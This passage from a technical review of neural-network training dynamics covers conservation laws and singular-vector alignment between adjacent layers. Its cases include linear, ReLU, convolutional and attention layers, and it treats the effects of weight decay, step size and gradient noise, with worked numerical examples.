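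*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) extends the analysis to networks with many outputs, in the limit where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion. The second layer starts at zero, and the first starts as a random matrix whose singular values all equal √(2ρ). As ρ shrinks, the whole network's singular directions still turn towards the target's in a fixed time, but its singular values emerge later, largest first. By time k·ln(1/ρ), the network has learned the target's singular values above 1/(2k), provided it has enough hidden units. Simulations with 500 inputs matched these predictions.

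Because of this special start, the result concerns alignment with the data, not alignment between the layers. The imbalance matrix is −2ρ times the identity, so W′ᵀW′ and WWᵀ differ only by a multiple of the identity and have the same eigenvectors. Once the second layer is nonzero, its input directions match the first layer's output directions exactly and keep matching throughout training. Independent random layers don't have this property, so their directions have to align during training, as a and p do in the example.

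### Depth, several outputs and correlated inputs

In deeper networks, alignment is no longer so much faster than learning. Atanasov and colleagues find that with L ≥ 3 layers, the time to align and the time to learn both grow as σ^(−(L−2)). Making the initial weights ten times smaller therefore makes both about ten times longer with three layers and about a hundred times longer with four. The scaling alone doesn't guarantee that alignment comes first, but in their simulations of three-layer networks with 30 inputs and 50 units per hidden layer, the first layer aligned with the target before the loss had halved.

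Wendin and Altafini prove that in nearly balanced networks of any depth, the matching gains of all the layers either grow together or stay near zero.

When a network has several outputs, the slowest direction should align before the network starts to learn the strongest. For two layers, Atanasov and colleagues express this condition as 1/s_min ≪ (1/s_max)·ln(s_max/σ²), where s_min and s_max are the target's smallest and largest nonzero singular values and σ is the scale of the initial weights. If s_min is 1, s_max is 4, and σ is 0.0001, the left side is 1 and the right side is about 5. A target with a wider range of singular values needs smaller initial weights.

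When the inputs are correlated, the first layer initially turns towards Σβ instead of β, where Σ is the input correlation matrix. For instance, with variances of 4 and 1 and β = (0.71, 0.71), it first approaches (0.97, 0.24), about 31 degrees away from β. It then has to turn back while the loss is falling, so the alignment with the data is no longer silent. The layers can remain aligned with each other during this turn. For small initial weights, Atanasov and colleagues derive that every layer stays nearly rank-one throughout training, while the shared directions change over time.

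In their experiments on nonlinear networks, Atanasov and colleagues instead track how well the neural tangent kernel agrees with the labels. This kernel describes how a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel settled at around time 50, before the loss began to fall at around time 300. They found the same pattern with whitened colour photographs, and in a small Wide-ResNet (a convolutional network with skip connections) trained on 100 whitened images. When they whitened the photographs only partially, the kernel kept changing as the loss fell.

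These experiments are good evidence that networks can find task-relevant features before their loss improves, but weaker evidence about alignment between adjacent layers. Even in a two-layer linear network, the kernel depends on the first layer only through WᵀW, which contains the layer's input directions and gains but not its output directions. In linear networks, the conservation law relates those output directions to the second layer's input directions. With a ReLU between the layers, only a weaker law about the size of their weights holds.

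### Balance measured from small random starts

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured balance directly in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. In the saddle-to-saddle regime, which small initial weights produce, training passes through a series of plateaus, and the network typically learns one mode after each. Their networks had two or four 12-by-12 layers and learned a target with singular values 1, 0.7 and 0.4 from one random example at a time.

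To compare the imbalance with the size of the weights, Corlouer and colleagues used the ratio

r = ‖W′ᵀW′ − WWᵀ‖ / (‖W′ᵀW′‖ + ‖WWᵀ‖)

where each norm is the Frobenius norm. The ratio is zero for balanced layers and can't exceed 1. From independent random starts, r fell during training at both depths. The numerator barely changed, and most of the improvement came from growth in the layers' norms. Networks that started balanced stayed approximately balanced under SGD. At every point in training they were much closer to balance than the others ever became.

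The size of the effect follows from the conservation law. By default, the initial weights in these experiments had a variance of 12⁻³ (a standard deviation of about 0.024). Two such layers have an imbalance of about 0.035 and an r of about 0.5. If the imbalance stayed constant while a two-layer network learned the target, r would fall to about 0.014.

The squared gains on the three learned modes would be at least 0.3 apart, so the perturbation bound from the previous section puts matching directions within roughly seven degrees of each other. The bound doesn't constrain the other nine modes. Corlouer and colleagues also report "alignment" of modes, but they mean that the whole network shares the target's singular vectors, not that adjacent layers share directions.

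With the more common starting variance of 1/12, the imbalance would be about 5, and the network could fit this target while its layers remained far from balanced.

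## Where the linear result fails: several outputs, convolutions and nonlinear units

Gradient flow keeps balanced linear layers aligned on any data. Layers that start aligned but unbalanced can lose alignment unless the data meet a strict condition. Convolutional layers have so few free weights that they may be unable to fit the data while staying aligned. A ReLU between two layers reduces the conservation law to one number per unit, which is too little to determine any direction. The full law does hold inside transformer attention heads.

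### Fixed directions need special data

Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked when a linear network with several outputs can stay aligned at every step of gradient descent. Their strict definition requires a starting point from which the network reaches zero training error with its layers aligned throughout. The directions between the layers must also stay fixed, so only the gains and the outermost directions may change.

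Let the columns of X hold the n training inputs and the columns of Y the desired outputs. Write C = XXᵀ/n for the input covariance and R = YXᵀ/n for the input-output correlation. For squared error and at least three square layers, they prove that such a starting point exists exactly when one pair of orthogonal matrices U and V makes both of these diagonal:

VᵀCV and UᵀRV

The reason is visible in the gradient. For squared error, the gradient with respect to the whole network's matrix M is MC − R. If the network is aligned, M = USVᵀ with S diagonal, and the downhill direction in the coordinates of U and V is

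UᵀRV − S(VᵀCV)

Each layer's update is this matrix multiplied by the other layers' gains, so it leaves the directions unchanged only if the matrix is diagonal. S changes during training but C and R don't, so the two terms must each be diagonal.

Whitened inputs always pass the test because C is the identity matrix, so VᵀCV is also the identity for any orthogonal V, and the singular vectors of R give the required pair. For example, the R with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) passes, with gains of about 1.62 and 0.62.

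The same R fails if the two inputs have variances 2 and 1. V must then consist of the coordinate axes, up to order and sign, because no other directions diagonalise C. UᵀRV can be diagonal only if the columns of R are orthogonal, but the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 1. An R with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) would work for the same inputs. In general, R works if and only if C and RᵀR commute.

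This is consistent with the earlier result that balanced networks stay aligned whatever the task, because that result doesn't require the directions to stay fixed. When two layers are aligned, their shared directions are eigenvectors of the imbalance matrix, which gradient flow keeps constant. In the earlier example of an aligned but unbalanced pair, that matrix has −96 and −24 on its diagonal. Its only eigenvectors lie along the axes, so the shared directions can't rotate without breaking the alignment. In a balanced network the imbalance matrix is zero and every direction is an eigenvector, so the shared directions can rotate while the layers stay aligned, even on data that fail the test.

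### Tasks that pass and tasks that don't

Several standard problems meet the condition:

- In autoencoding, the network has to reproduce its input, so R = C and the eigenvectors of C serve as both U and V.
- In matrix factorisation, X is the identity and the network has to reproduce a given matrix Y, which is the whitened case again.
- In matrix inversion, Y is the identity, and the singular vectors of X diagonalise both C and R.

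In matrix sensing, a related problem, the network has to match several weighted sums of the entries of a hidden matrix. The linear result holds for this problem only if all the weighting matrices have the same singular vectors.

Networks with one output are an exception to the data condition. If every layer starts with a single nonzero gain and the layers are aligned, each update to a middle layer stays along that layer's existing directions. Only the first layer's input direction turns, which the definition allows. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that such a start works for any convex, twice-differentiable loss, provided the network can fit the data and gradient descent avoids the point where all the weights are zero.

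They also trained linear networks with two hidden layers on three tasks where the linear result fails. One was regression with nine random inputs and targets in nine dimensions. The other two were classification of 256 handwritten MNIST digits, once with squared error and once with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. None of the networks preserved its alignment. The cross-entropy result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only squared error. Their measure averages agreement equally over all directions, however small their gains, so it doesn't show whether the strongest directions lost alignment as much as the weak ones.

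### Losing alignment and ending with it

A network that can't preserve alignment at every step may still be aligned when training ends. In the failing two-by-two example, the inputs have variances 2 and 1, so the map that fits the data is RC⁻¹, with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 1) and gains of about 1.46 and 0.34. If a three-layer network starts with an imbalance of 0.01 between adjacent layers and gradient flow fits this map, each layer's squared gains end near 1.29 and 0.49. The perturbation bound used earlier then limits the angle between matching directions to about a degree.

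Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect something similar for networks whose weights start close to zero, but do not prove it. Such networks tend to end near the solution with the smallest weights, which for two layers is aligned and balanced, as noted earlier.

### Convolutions

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image. The layer is still linear, so we can write it as a matrix, but most entries are zero and the rest repeat the filter's few weights. For 28 by 28 images and one 3 by 3 filter, the matrix has 614,656 entries but only nine free numbers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that training the filter amounts to taking the ordinary gradient step for the full matrix and then projecting it onto the matrices that the filter can produce. This projection prevents the cancellation that the conservation law depends on.

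Their theorem on such layers concerns the end of training. Suppose every layer is a k by k matrix with the same structure and r free numbers, where r is less than k − 1, and there are at least k training examples in general position. Then no network that fits the data exactly is aligned, whatever the starting weights or optimiser, unless every layer is a multiple of the identity.

The proof compares degrees of freedom. If an aligned network fits the data, its first layer's input directions must be singular vectors of the map from inputs to targets. Choosing a full set of perpendicular directions in 784 dimensions takes 306,936 numbers, and a 3 by 3 filter has only nine. Layers with many equal gains have more freedom because their singular vectors are not unique. The condition r < k − 1 ensures that this extra freedom is still not enough.

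The theorem is less relevant to practical networks than it sounds, because data in "general position" are also very hard to fit. A general k by k map has k² free parameters, while a network with L layers has at most Lr. With 3 by 3 filters on 28 by 28 images, an exact fit would need more than 68,000 layers. A shallower convolutional network can fit only special targets, and the theorem doesn't rule out alignment for those.

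Some convolutional networks are always aligned. If a layer applies a single filter that wraps around the edges of the image, it changes only the size and phase of each of a fixed set of waves. All such layers use the same waves, so the waves stay separate whatever the filters are, although a wave with a large gain in one layer may have a small gain in the next.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also ran two experiments outside the theorem's conditions. One network factorised a 4 by 4 matrix using layers whose weight matrices were constant along each diagonal. The other had two hidden convolutional layers and learned to reproduce a single handwritten digit. Neither network preserved its alignment. These experiments support the weaker claim that weight sharing disrupts alignment during training, even with little data.

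### What survives a ReLU

Hidden unit i has incoming weights wᵢ, which form row i of W, and outgoing weights aᵢ, which form column i of W′. Doubling wᵢ and halving aᵢ doesn't change the network's function, because a ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles. If both layers are linear, any invertible mixing of the hidden units can also leave the function unchanged. With a ReLU, mixing units generally changes the function, and rescaling each unit's weights in this way is the only continuous change that preserves it.

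The conservation law shrinks accordingly. Du and colleagues prove that under gradient flow

|aᵢ|² − |wᵢ|²

stays constant for every unit. These differences are the diagonal entries of the imbalance matrix. To see why, let h be the input to the layer, zᵢ = wᵢ·h the input to the unit, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the next layer's inputs. The gradient for aᵢ is g times the unit's output, and the gradient for wᵢ is (aᵢ·g)h if the unit is on and zero if it is off. Multiplying each gradient by its own weights gives the same number, (aᵢ·g) times the unit's output. The two squared lengths therefore change at the same rate.

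The off-diagonal entries, aᵢ·aⱼ − wᵢ·wⱼ, compare one unit with another. A training example that turns both units on leaves the entry unchanged, as in a linear network, and so does an example that turns both off. But if only unit i is on, the example changes the entry at the rate

zⱼ(aᵢ·g) − zᵢ(aⱼ·g)

which is generally not zero. Units that respond to different inputs thus create imbalance between them as they learn, even from a perfectly balanced start.

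With 100 hidden units, the imbalance matrix has 5,050 independent entries, but with a ReLU only 100 of them are conserved, one per unit. Earlier work showed that, apart from exceptional weight settings, every conserved quantity of a two-layer ReLU network is a function of these per-unit entries. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends this result to two convolutional layers with a ReLU between them. In that case, each hidden channel has one conserved quantity, the total squared weight of its outgoing filters minus that of its incoming filters.

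### Balanced units with unaligned layers

Balance at every unit says very little about directions. Suppose that two layers with two hidden units between them have

| Matrix | Rows | Strongest direction |
|---|---|---|
| WWᵀ | (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| W′ᵀW′ | (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

Every diagonal entry is 1, so each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Yet the first layer's strongest output direction is perpendicular to the second layer's strongest input direction, and the layer alignment is zero. The two units have nearly parallel incoming weights, so they respond to almost the same inputs, but their outgoing weights point in nearly opposite directions. The per-unit law doesn't prevent training from reaching such an arrangement.

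The law does control the size of the layers. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1,000 examples. The squared norms of its layers were about 10, 1 and 0.1 at the start, and 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5 after 10,000 steps of gradient descent. The difference between the first two layers barely changed, but their ratio fell from about 10 to 1.2.

### Nonlinear networks whose weights keep growing

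For linear classifiers, growing weights eventually force adjacent layers to align. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, study the same kind of growth in nonlinear networks that are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. These networks can include ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers, but not constant offsets or skip connections. The loss is logistic or exponential, and training starts from a point where the network already classifies every example correctly and the total loss is small enough.

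Under these conditions they prove that the direction of the weights, taken as one long vector, converges. The network's predictions also converge, apart from their overall scale. This is harder to prove than it may seem, because gradient flow spirals forever on some smooth homogeneous functions.

In the paper's second result, "alignment" means that the downhill gradient comes to point in the same direction as the weight vector. The result requires the network's gradients to be continuous, which excludes the ordinary ReLU but allows its square. It doesn't show whether one layer's output directions match the next layer's input directions.

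As the weights grow, the differences that the conservation laws hold constant become negligible beside them. With a ReLU between two layers, the limiting weights are therefore exactly balanced at every unit, as they are in the two-unit example. Adjacent layers with no nonlinearity between them still obey the full conservation law, so in the limit they are fully balanced and their directions match wherever the gains differ.

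As with linear classifiers, the argument gives no rate. Its starting condition also leaves out the early part of training, when the network is still learning to classify the examples.

### Exact conservation inside attention

Transformers contain pairs of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. An attention head decides how much each position in a text should draw on every other position. It multiplies the list of numbers at one position, x, by a query matrix Q, and the list at another position, y, by a key matrix K. The score for the pair is the inner product of the results:

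(Qx)·(Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy

Softmax, a nonlinear function, turns the scores into weights. The head uses these weights to average the lists produced by a value matrix V, and an output matrix O maps the average back to the original size. The scores depend on Q and K only through QᵀK. If O has the same shape as V, the head's output depends on V and O only through OᵀV.

Marcotte and colleagues prove that gradient flow therefore preserves two full matrices in each head:

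QQᵀ − KKᵀ and VVᵀ − OOᵀ

The query-key matrix is the imbalance matrix with K as the earlier layer and Qᵀ as the later one. If a head starts balanced, the output directions of Q and K match throughout training. For a single head, all conserved quantities are functions of the two conserved matrices, apart from exceptional weight settings. With several heads, each head still obeys its own two conservation laws, but it is not known whether there are others.

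The law doesn't guarantee that heads with ordinary starting weights become aligned. Suppose Q and K are 64 by 768 matrices with random entries of standard deviation 0.02. The largest singular value of their imbalance is then about 0.25. If the leading squared singular values are about 5 apart after training, the perturbation bound puts the matching directions within roughly three degrees of each other. If they are only 0.1 apart, the bound doesn't limit the angle between those directions.

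The conservation laws also don't hold between blocks. A skip connection around a block doesn't change the laws inside it, because adding the input to the output doesn't affect the derivatives with respect to the block's weights. But the next block receives the input that bypassed the first block as well as the first block's output, so the last matrix of the first block and the first matrix of the next don't act as adjacent linear layers. Rotating the first block's output would require rotating the bypassed input too.

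For residual image networks with two-layer ReLU blocks, Marcotte and colleagues prove that no conserved quantity depends only on such a pair of matrices if the second block's filters are as large as the image. They did not prove this for transformers, and their analysis omits the normalisation layers that transformers normally contain. The conservation laws therefore give a reason to look for alignment between queries and keys, or between values and outputs, but not between consecutive blocks.

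### Four sources of misalignment

Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, examines what replaces the conservation law when the units are nonlinear. The comparison is between the output directions of a layer and the directions to which the rest of the network is sensitive. WWᵀ holds the output directions and squared gains. A second matrix, H, holds the sensitivities. To obtain it, take the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's output Wx, multiply it by its own transpose, and average over inputs. The mismatch is

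H(WWᵀ) − (WWᵀ)H

which is zero exactly when the two matrices have a common set of eigenvectors. If W were followed by just one linear layer W′, H would be W′ᵀW′ and the mismatch would test the alignment of adjacent layers, ignoring the order of the gains. In deeper networks H depends on all the later layers, so the mismatch is not the angle between neighbours.

Nyström proves that the mismatch at any hidden layer is the sum of four terms:

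- Transport is the mismatch at the next layer, passed back through the weights and the on-off gates of the ReLUs.
- Imbalance arises when the average sensitivity at the next layer doesn't commute with the imbalance matrix.
- Fluctuation arises because the network's sensitivity varies from input to input.
- The gate term arises when the pattern of active units doesn't commute with WWᵀ.

In a linear network, the fluctuation and gate terms are zero, and if the network is also balanced, so is the imbalance term. The mismatch at the final layer is always zero, so a balanced linear network has no mismatch to transport to other layers, and every layer has zero mismatch. Nonlinear units can create mismatch at any hidden layer.

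In experiments with small ReLU networks, the mismatch did not shrink as the error fell. Nyström trained networks with four hidden layers of 32 units on 256 points from an artificial regression task. As the error fell from a tenth to a thousandth of its starting value, the normalised mismatch at the first layer rose from 0.045 to 0.081. In the later hidden layers it hardly changed.

The imbalance term was the largest of the four in the interior layers, but the transport term partly cancelled it, so the total mismatch was only about 30% of the combined size of the terms. Networks trained to predict the strength of concrete and the heating needs of buildings showed the same pattern. Nyström notes that the mismatch can be split exactly in other ways, so the ranking of the terms depends partly on how one defines them.

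To test the role of imbalance, Nyström multiplied one layer of a network by a factor c and divided the next by c. This changes the imbalance but not the network's initial function. The table shows the middle layer after training, averaged over ten networks. Each share is a fraction of the summed squares of the four terms. A cosine of −1 would mean transport and imbalance point in exactly opposite directions.

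| Factor c | Transport share | Imbalance share | Cosine between them | Total mismatch as a fraction of the terms' combined size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 50% | −1.00 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 24% | 49% | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 50% | −0.09 | 0.48 |

The starting imbalance, relative to the size of the weights, was 0.91 for both c = 1/2 and c = 2, compared with 0.51 without rescaling. Yet transport cancelled almost all of the imbalance term in one case and hardly any in the other. Rescaling also changes the sizes of the two layers and how they train, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance. But it does show that the amount of imbalance alone isn't enough to predict how much of the mismatch will cancel.

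## How step size, noise, weight decay and the optimiser change balance

The imbalance matrix stays constant only under gradient flow on the loss alone. Practical training takes finite steps, estimates gradients from random batches, usually applies weight decay, and often uses an optimiser other than plain gradient descent. All of these change the imbalance. Weight decay removes it from linear layers, and very large steps can too. Noise can push layers towards balance or away from it, depending on the data.

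### One function, many factorisations

Take two layers that both equal diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first component and leaves the second unchanged. Their product is diag(4, 1), their top directions coincide, and their squared weights add up to 10. Now multiply the first layer by the shear S with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let the second layer undo it:

W = S · diag(2, 1), with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1)

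W′ = diag(2, 1) · S⁻¹, with rows (2, −2) and (0, 1)

The product W′W is still diag(4, 1), so the network computes the same function. But the cosine |u₁·v′₁| has dropped to 0.47 and the squared weights now add up to 15. The next table replaces the 1 in the top right corner of S with other values.

| Strength of the shear | Sum of squared weights | Cosine between top directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
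| 0.5 | 11.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 55 | 0.08 |

The cosine therefore depends on how the weights store the function, which matters for anyone who wants to read a computation off the weights.

The sum of squared weights is smallest exactly when the layers are balanced. To see why, insert I + εB after the first layer and its inverse before the second, where B is a symmetric matrix and ε is small. To first order, the sum changes by

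2ε · tr(B(WWᵀ − W′ᵀW′))

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. If the imbalance matrix isn't zero, some choice of B makes this negative, so the sum can still fall. If it is zero, the sum is at its minimum. This is because the sum is a convex function of t when we insert the matrix exponential e^(tB), and every invertible matrix is such an exponential followed by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't affect the sum.

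Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved a version of this for pairs of layers. *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network* (Lindsey and Menon, 2025) proves it for any depth, assuming square layers and a full-rank product. The factorisations with the least norm are exactly the balanced ones, and they differ only by rotations or reflections between the layers.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss, so every layer also shrinks at λ times its own size. Write Δ for the imbalance matrix W′ᵀW′ − WWᵀ. The loss changes both terms at the same rate, as before, so its effect on Δ cancels. The decay contributes −2λW′ᵀW′ to the first term and −2λWWᵀ to the second. Together these give

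dΔ/dt = −2λΔ, and so Δ(t) = e^(−2λt) Δ(0)

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) credits this result to Kobayashi and colleagues and states it for any differentiable loss that depends on the two layers through their product. The result therefore also covers linear pairs inside nonlinear networks, such as the query and key matrices of an attention head.

A network can become balanced without changing its function. Lindsey and Menon hold the product of the weight matrices fixed and let the weights move in whichever direction reduces the sum of their squares fastest. Every entry of the imbalance matrix then decays exponentially at the same rate. They propose viewing training as two flows, one that restores balance without changing the function and one that changes the function while keeping the network balanced.

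In practice the decay can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, plain gradient descent halves the imbalance about every 7,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, halving it takes about 700,000 steps.

Weight decay also changes what the network learns. In a balanced two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and half the squared error as the loss, a mode of strength s adds λs to the penalty. A mode with target c then settles at c − λ, and one with a target below λ shrinks to zero. Weight decay therefore aligns only the modes with targets above λ, because a mode with zero strength has no well-defined direction.

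If a ReLU separates the layers, the same calculation applies to each hidden unit, so the difference between the squared lengths of its outgoing and incoming weights decays as e^(−2λt). The off-diagonal entries of Δ don't follow this rule. The two-unit example in the previous section was balanced at every unit but had a layer alignment of zero. Rescaling its units can't reduce its norm further, so the minimum-norm argument doesn't imply that its layers will align.

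### Large steps

Let P be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W′W. A gradient step of size η changes W by −ηW′ᵀP and W′ by −ηPWᵀ. In Δ, the terms proportional to η cancel but the squared terms remain:

Δ(new) = Δ(old) + η²(WPᵀPWᵀ − W′ᵀPPᵀW′)

For two single weights a and b with target c, error r = ab − c and loss r²/2, this simplifies to

b² − a² is multiplied by 1 − η²r²

Each step therefore reduces the gap, provided η|r| is below √2. If training converges, the error decays to zero and part of the gap remains. With small steps nearly all of it remains, because the total reduction over training is proportional to η. The gap vanishes only if the error keeps recurring, which happens when the step is too large for the curvature of the loss.

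Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum whose sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. For the two weights, the sharpness at a minimum is a² + b², so the balanced minimum is the flattest. If the target is 1 and the weights are 2 and 0.5, the sharpness is 4.25, compared with 2 at balance. With a step size below 0.47, the weights can stay where they are. At 0.6, they can settle only where a² + b² is at most 3.33, which still permits a gap between a² and b² of up to 2.67, compared with 3.75 at the start. Above 1, even the balanced minimum is unstable.

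Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, analyse this last regime for any depth. The edge of stability is the condition, common in practice, in which the sharpness hovers around 2/η. They set the last layer to zero and every other layer to a small multiple α of the identity, and train the network to match a target matrix. For a mode with target c, the balanced minimum has sharpness

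S = L · c^(2−2/L)

which is also the factor by which depth scales the mode's growth rate when it reaches its target. If η lies between 2/S and 2√2/S and α is small enough, the gap in squared gains between the last layer and any other never grows. It strictly shrinks at every step that starts with the mode below its target. Since the mode oscillates around the target, the gap tends to zero.

In one experiment, a network with three 50 by 50 layers learned a target with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9. The gap fell steadily to zero when the step size was above 0.036, which is large enough to make all three modes oscillate. The range is narrow because the upper limit for the strongest mode is 0.044. The condition on α is much looser. At a step size of 0.036, α can be as high as about 0.7 for the strongest mode, and the experiment used 0.01.

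The theorem concerns only the layers' gains and assumes that their singular vectors already match. Ghosh and colleagues leave open how large steps affect layers that start misaligned. The oscillations prevent the loss from converging, so Ghosh and colleagues suggest lowering the learning rate after the network has reached a flat region. They expect nonlinear networks to behave differently, because negative curvature can let the weights escape the oscillation.

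### Sharing a signal between parallel branches

Large steps also affect how a network divides a signal between parallel branches. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, study networks whose output is the sum of H branches (which they call pathways), each a chain of L linear layers. The layers within each branch start balanced and aligned, and stay that way.

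Under gradient flow, larger modes grow faster, so a branch that starts slightly ahead ends up with almost the whole signal. Kim and Lee prove that, for more than two layers, the flattest minimum of this kind instead divides each mode equally between the branches. With H branches of L layers, its sharpness is H^(2/L−1) times that of the single-branch solution. For two branches of 20 layers and a target of 1, equal division lowers the sharpness from 20 to 10.7 and raises the largest stable step size from 0.1 to 0.187. With two layers the factor is 1, so dividing a mode between branches doesn't change the sharpness.

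In their simulations of this network, small steps left the signal in one branch. With steps above 0.1, one branch still dominated at first, but as its strength approached the target, its sharpness exceeded 2/η and it began to oscillate. The oscillations moved signal to the other branch until the sharpness fell back to 2/η. Step sizes in the middle of the range leave the signal unequally divided between the branches, and only those at the top of the range divide it equally.

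A step that is too large can make the dominant branch overshoot through zero and change sign, which ends the process. Kim and Lee calculate a worst-case step-size limit that prevents this. It is always above the classical limit of 2/S, and their ratio grows with the logarithm of depth. Kim and Lee saw similar rebalancing in a small tanh network with two three-layer branches.

Large steps correct initial imbalance between layers, whereas gradient flow creates imbalance between branches even when there is almost none at the start. The layers within every branch are perfectly aligned whether a signal travels along one branch or several, so we can't tell these two cases apart by measuring alignment.

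### Noise

Suppose that each step uses one random example, with input x, desired output y and error r = W′Wx − y. For half the squared error, P is then rxᵀ, and the formula for a finite step gives an average change in Δ of η² times

W E[|r|²xxᵀ] Wᵀ − W′ᵀ E[|x|²rrᵀ] W′

where E is the average over examples. The noise stops changing the imbalance on average when the two terms are equal. This condition usually differs from balance.

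For two single weights, the conditions agree. A step on one example multiplies b² − a² by 1 − η²r²x², so the gap keeps shrinking after the average gradient has reached zero, unless the network fits every example exactly. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive an exponential decay whose rate is proportional to the learning rate and the variance of the gradient, and inversely proportional to the batch size. Weight decay adds to this rate. If we add independent noise to each weight, instead of the noise that comes from sampling examples, the gap grows without limit. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) also finds a rate proportional to the variance of the noise, and attributes the effect to the finite size of the steps.

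With matrices, noise can unbalance layers. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, work out the equilibrium for a two-layer linear network that has learned the correct function from noisy labels. Without weight decay, it satisfies

W Σₓ Wᵀ = W′ᵀ Σₑ W′

where Σₓ and Σₑ are the covariances of the inputs and the label noise, each divided by the sum of its diagonal entries. If both are the same in every direction, the layers are perfectly aligned, but their squared gains are in the ratio of the number of inputs to the number of outputs. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the first layer's squared gains are ten times the second's. A network that starts balanced then drifts out of balance.

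Unequal input variances can also misalign the layers' singular directions. Suppose the two inputs have variances 4 and 1, both outputs have equal label noise, and the learned function has gains of 4 and 1 along input directions at 45 degrees to the axes. At the noise equilibrium, the layers' top directions are about 25 degrees apart (cosine 0.91). Weight decay without noise would bring the cosine to 1.

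The 2024 paper's experiments support the theory. In two-layer linear networks, SGD reached the predicted equilibrium, while full-batch gradient descent from the same initial weights ended more than a factor of ten away from it. The formula also predicted the outcome for a two-layer tanh network trained with SGD to reproduce 40 random inputs, with extra label noise on one output. Gradient descent again produced a different arrangement.

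In deeper linear networks, the noise equilibrium looks quite different from a balanced network. The next table compares the two for three layers whose product has gains of 8 and 1, with inputs and label noise that are the same in every direction.

| Arrangement | First layer's gains | Middle layer's gains | Last layer's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Noise equilibrium | 2.20 and 0.78 | 1.65 and 1.65 | 2.20 and 0.78 |

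At the noise equilibrium, the middle layer rotates its input and scales it uniformly. The two channels still pass through separately, but because the middle layer's gains are equal, the measured cosine between its singular vectors and those of an adjacent layer could take any value. In a deep linear network trained on handwritten digits without weight decay, the interior layers converged to a common norm, while the first and last layers had different norms, whether the layers started with equal or unequal norms.

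These drifts can take much longer than learning the task. In the SGD experiments of Corlouer and colleagues, for example, the imbalance barely changed while the networks learned. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) offers a general theory in which finite steps and noise act together as a force that breaks continuous symmetries, including the freedom to move weight between layers.

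### The canonical representation hypothesis

Noise and weight decay together might also align layers in nonlinear networks. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the canonical representation hypothesis, which concerns a single layer with input side a and output side b. On each side, H is the average of each activation vector times its own transpose, and G is the same average for the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations. The hypothesis states that six relations hold after training, where ∝ means "is proportional to".

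| Quantities compared | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and gradients | Hₐ ∝ Gₐ | H_b ∝ G_b |
| Activations and weights | Hₐ ∝ WᵀW | H_b ∝ WWᵀ |
| Gradients and weights | Gₐ ∝ WᵀW | G_b ∝ WWᵀ |

In the proof, gradient noise spreads the activations out and weight decay contracts them, so the two effects must cancel once the averages stop changing. The proof assumes that activations and gradients have nearly constant length across examples, and that the weights are at a local minimum with WWᵀ and WᵀW steady on average. These conditions are hard to satisfy together because noise keeps the weights moving. When weight decay is weak, most of the relations may also take longer to develop than a practical training run lasts.

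If two adjacent layers have no nonlinearity between them, the first layer's output is the second layer's input. H_b for the first layer is therefore the same matrix as Hₐ for the second, and the relations between activations and weights give WWᵀ ∝ W′ᵀW′. The left singular vectors of W would then match the right singular vectors of W′, in the same order, and the two layers' singular values would be proportional.

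A ReLU breaks this link because it changes the first layer's outputs before the second layer receives them. Each layer can then satisfy all six relations even if its output directions don't match the next layer's input directions. If all six hold exactly, each of the matrices is proportional to a projection, so the layer's nonzero gains are all equal. We can then compare only the subspaces that adjacent layers use, not individual singular vectors.

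The experiments measured correlations between the matrices' entries. In an 18-layer residual network trained on small colour photographs, correlations in the last two layers exceeded 0.7 early in training. A six-layer fully connected network closely satisfied all six relations under strong weight decay, but only one relation on each side held well under weak decay. In a transformer with 100 million parameters, the test covered only the relation between activations and gradients at the outputs of attention heads. The correlations were well above a random baseline of 0.14. Convolutional layers showed weaker agreement than fully connected ones.

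Even if only one relation holds on each side, the three matrices on that side are powers of one another within a common subspace, so they share directions but not relative strengths. In the transformer, the strengths of the activation directions grew roughly as the cube of the gradient strengths in the first layer, as the square in the second, and in direct proportion in later layers.

### Momentum, Adam and Muon

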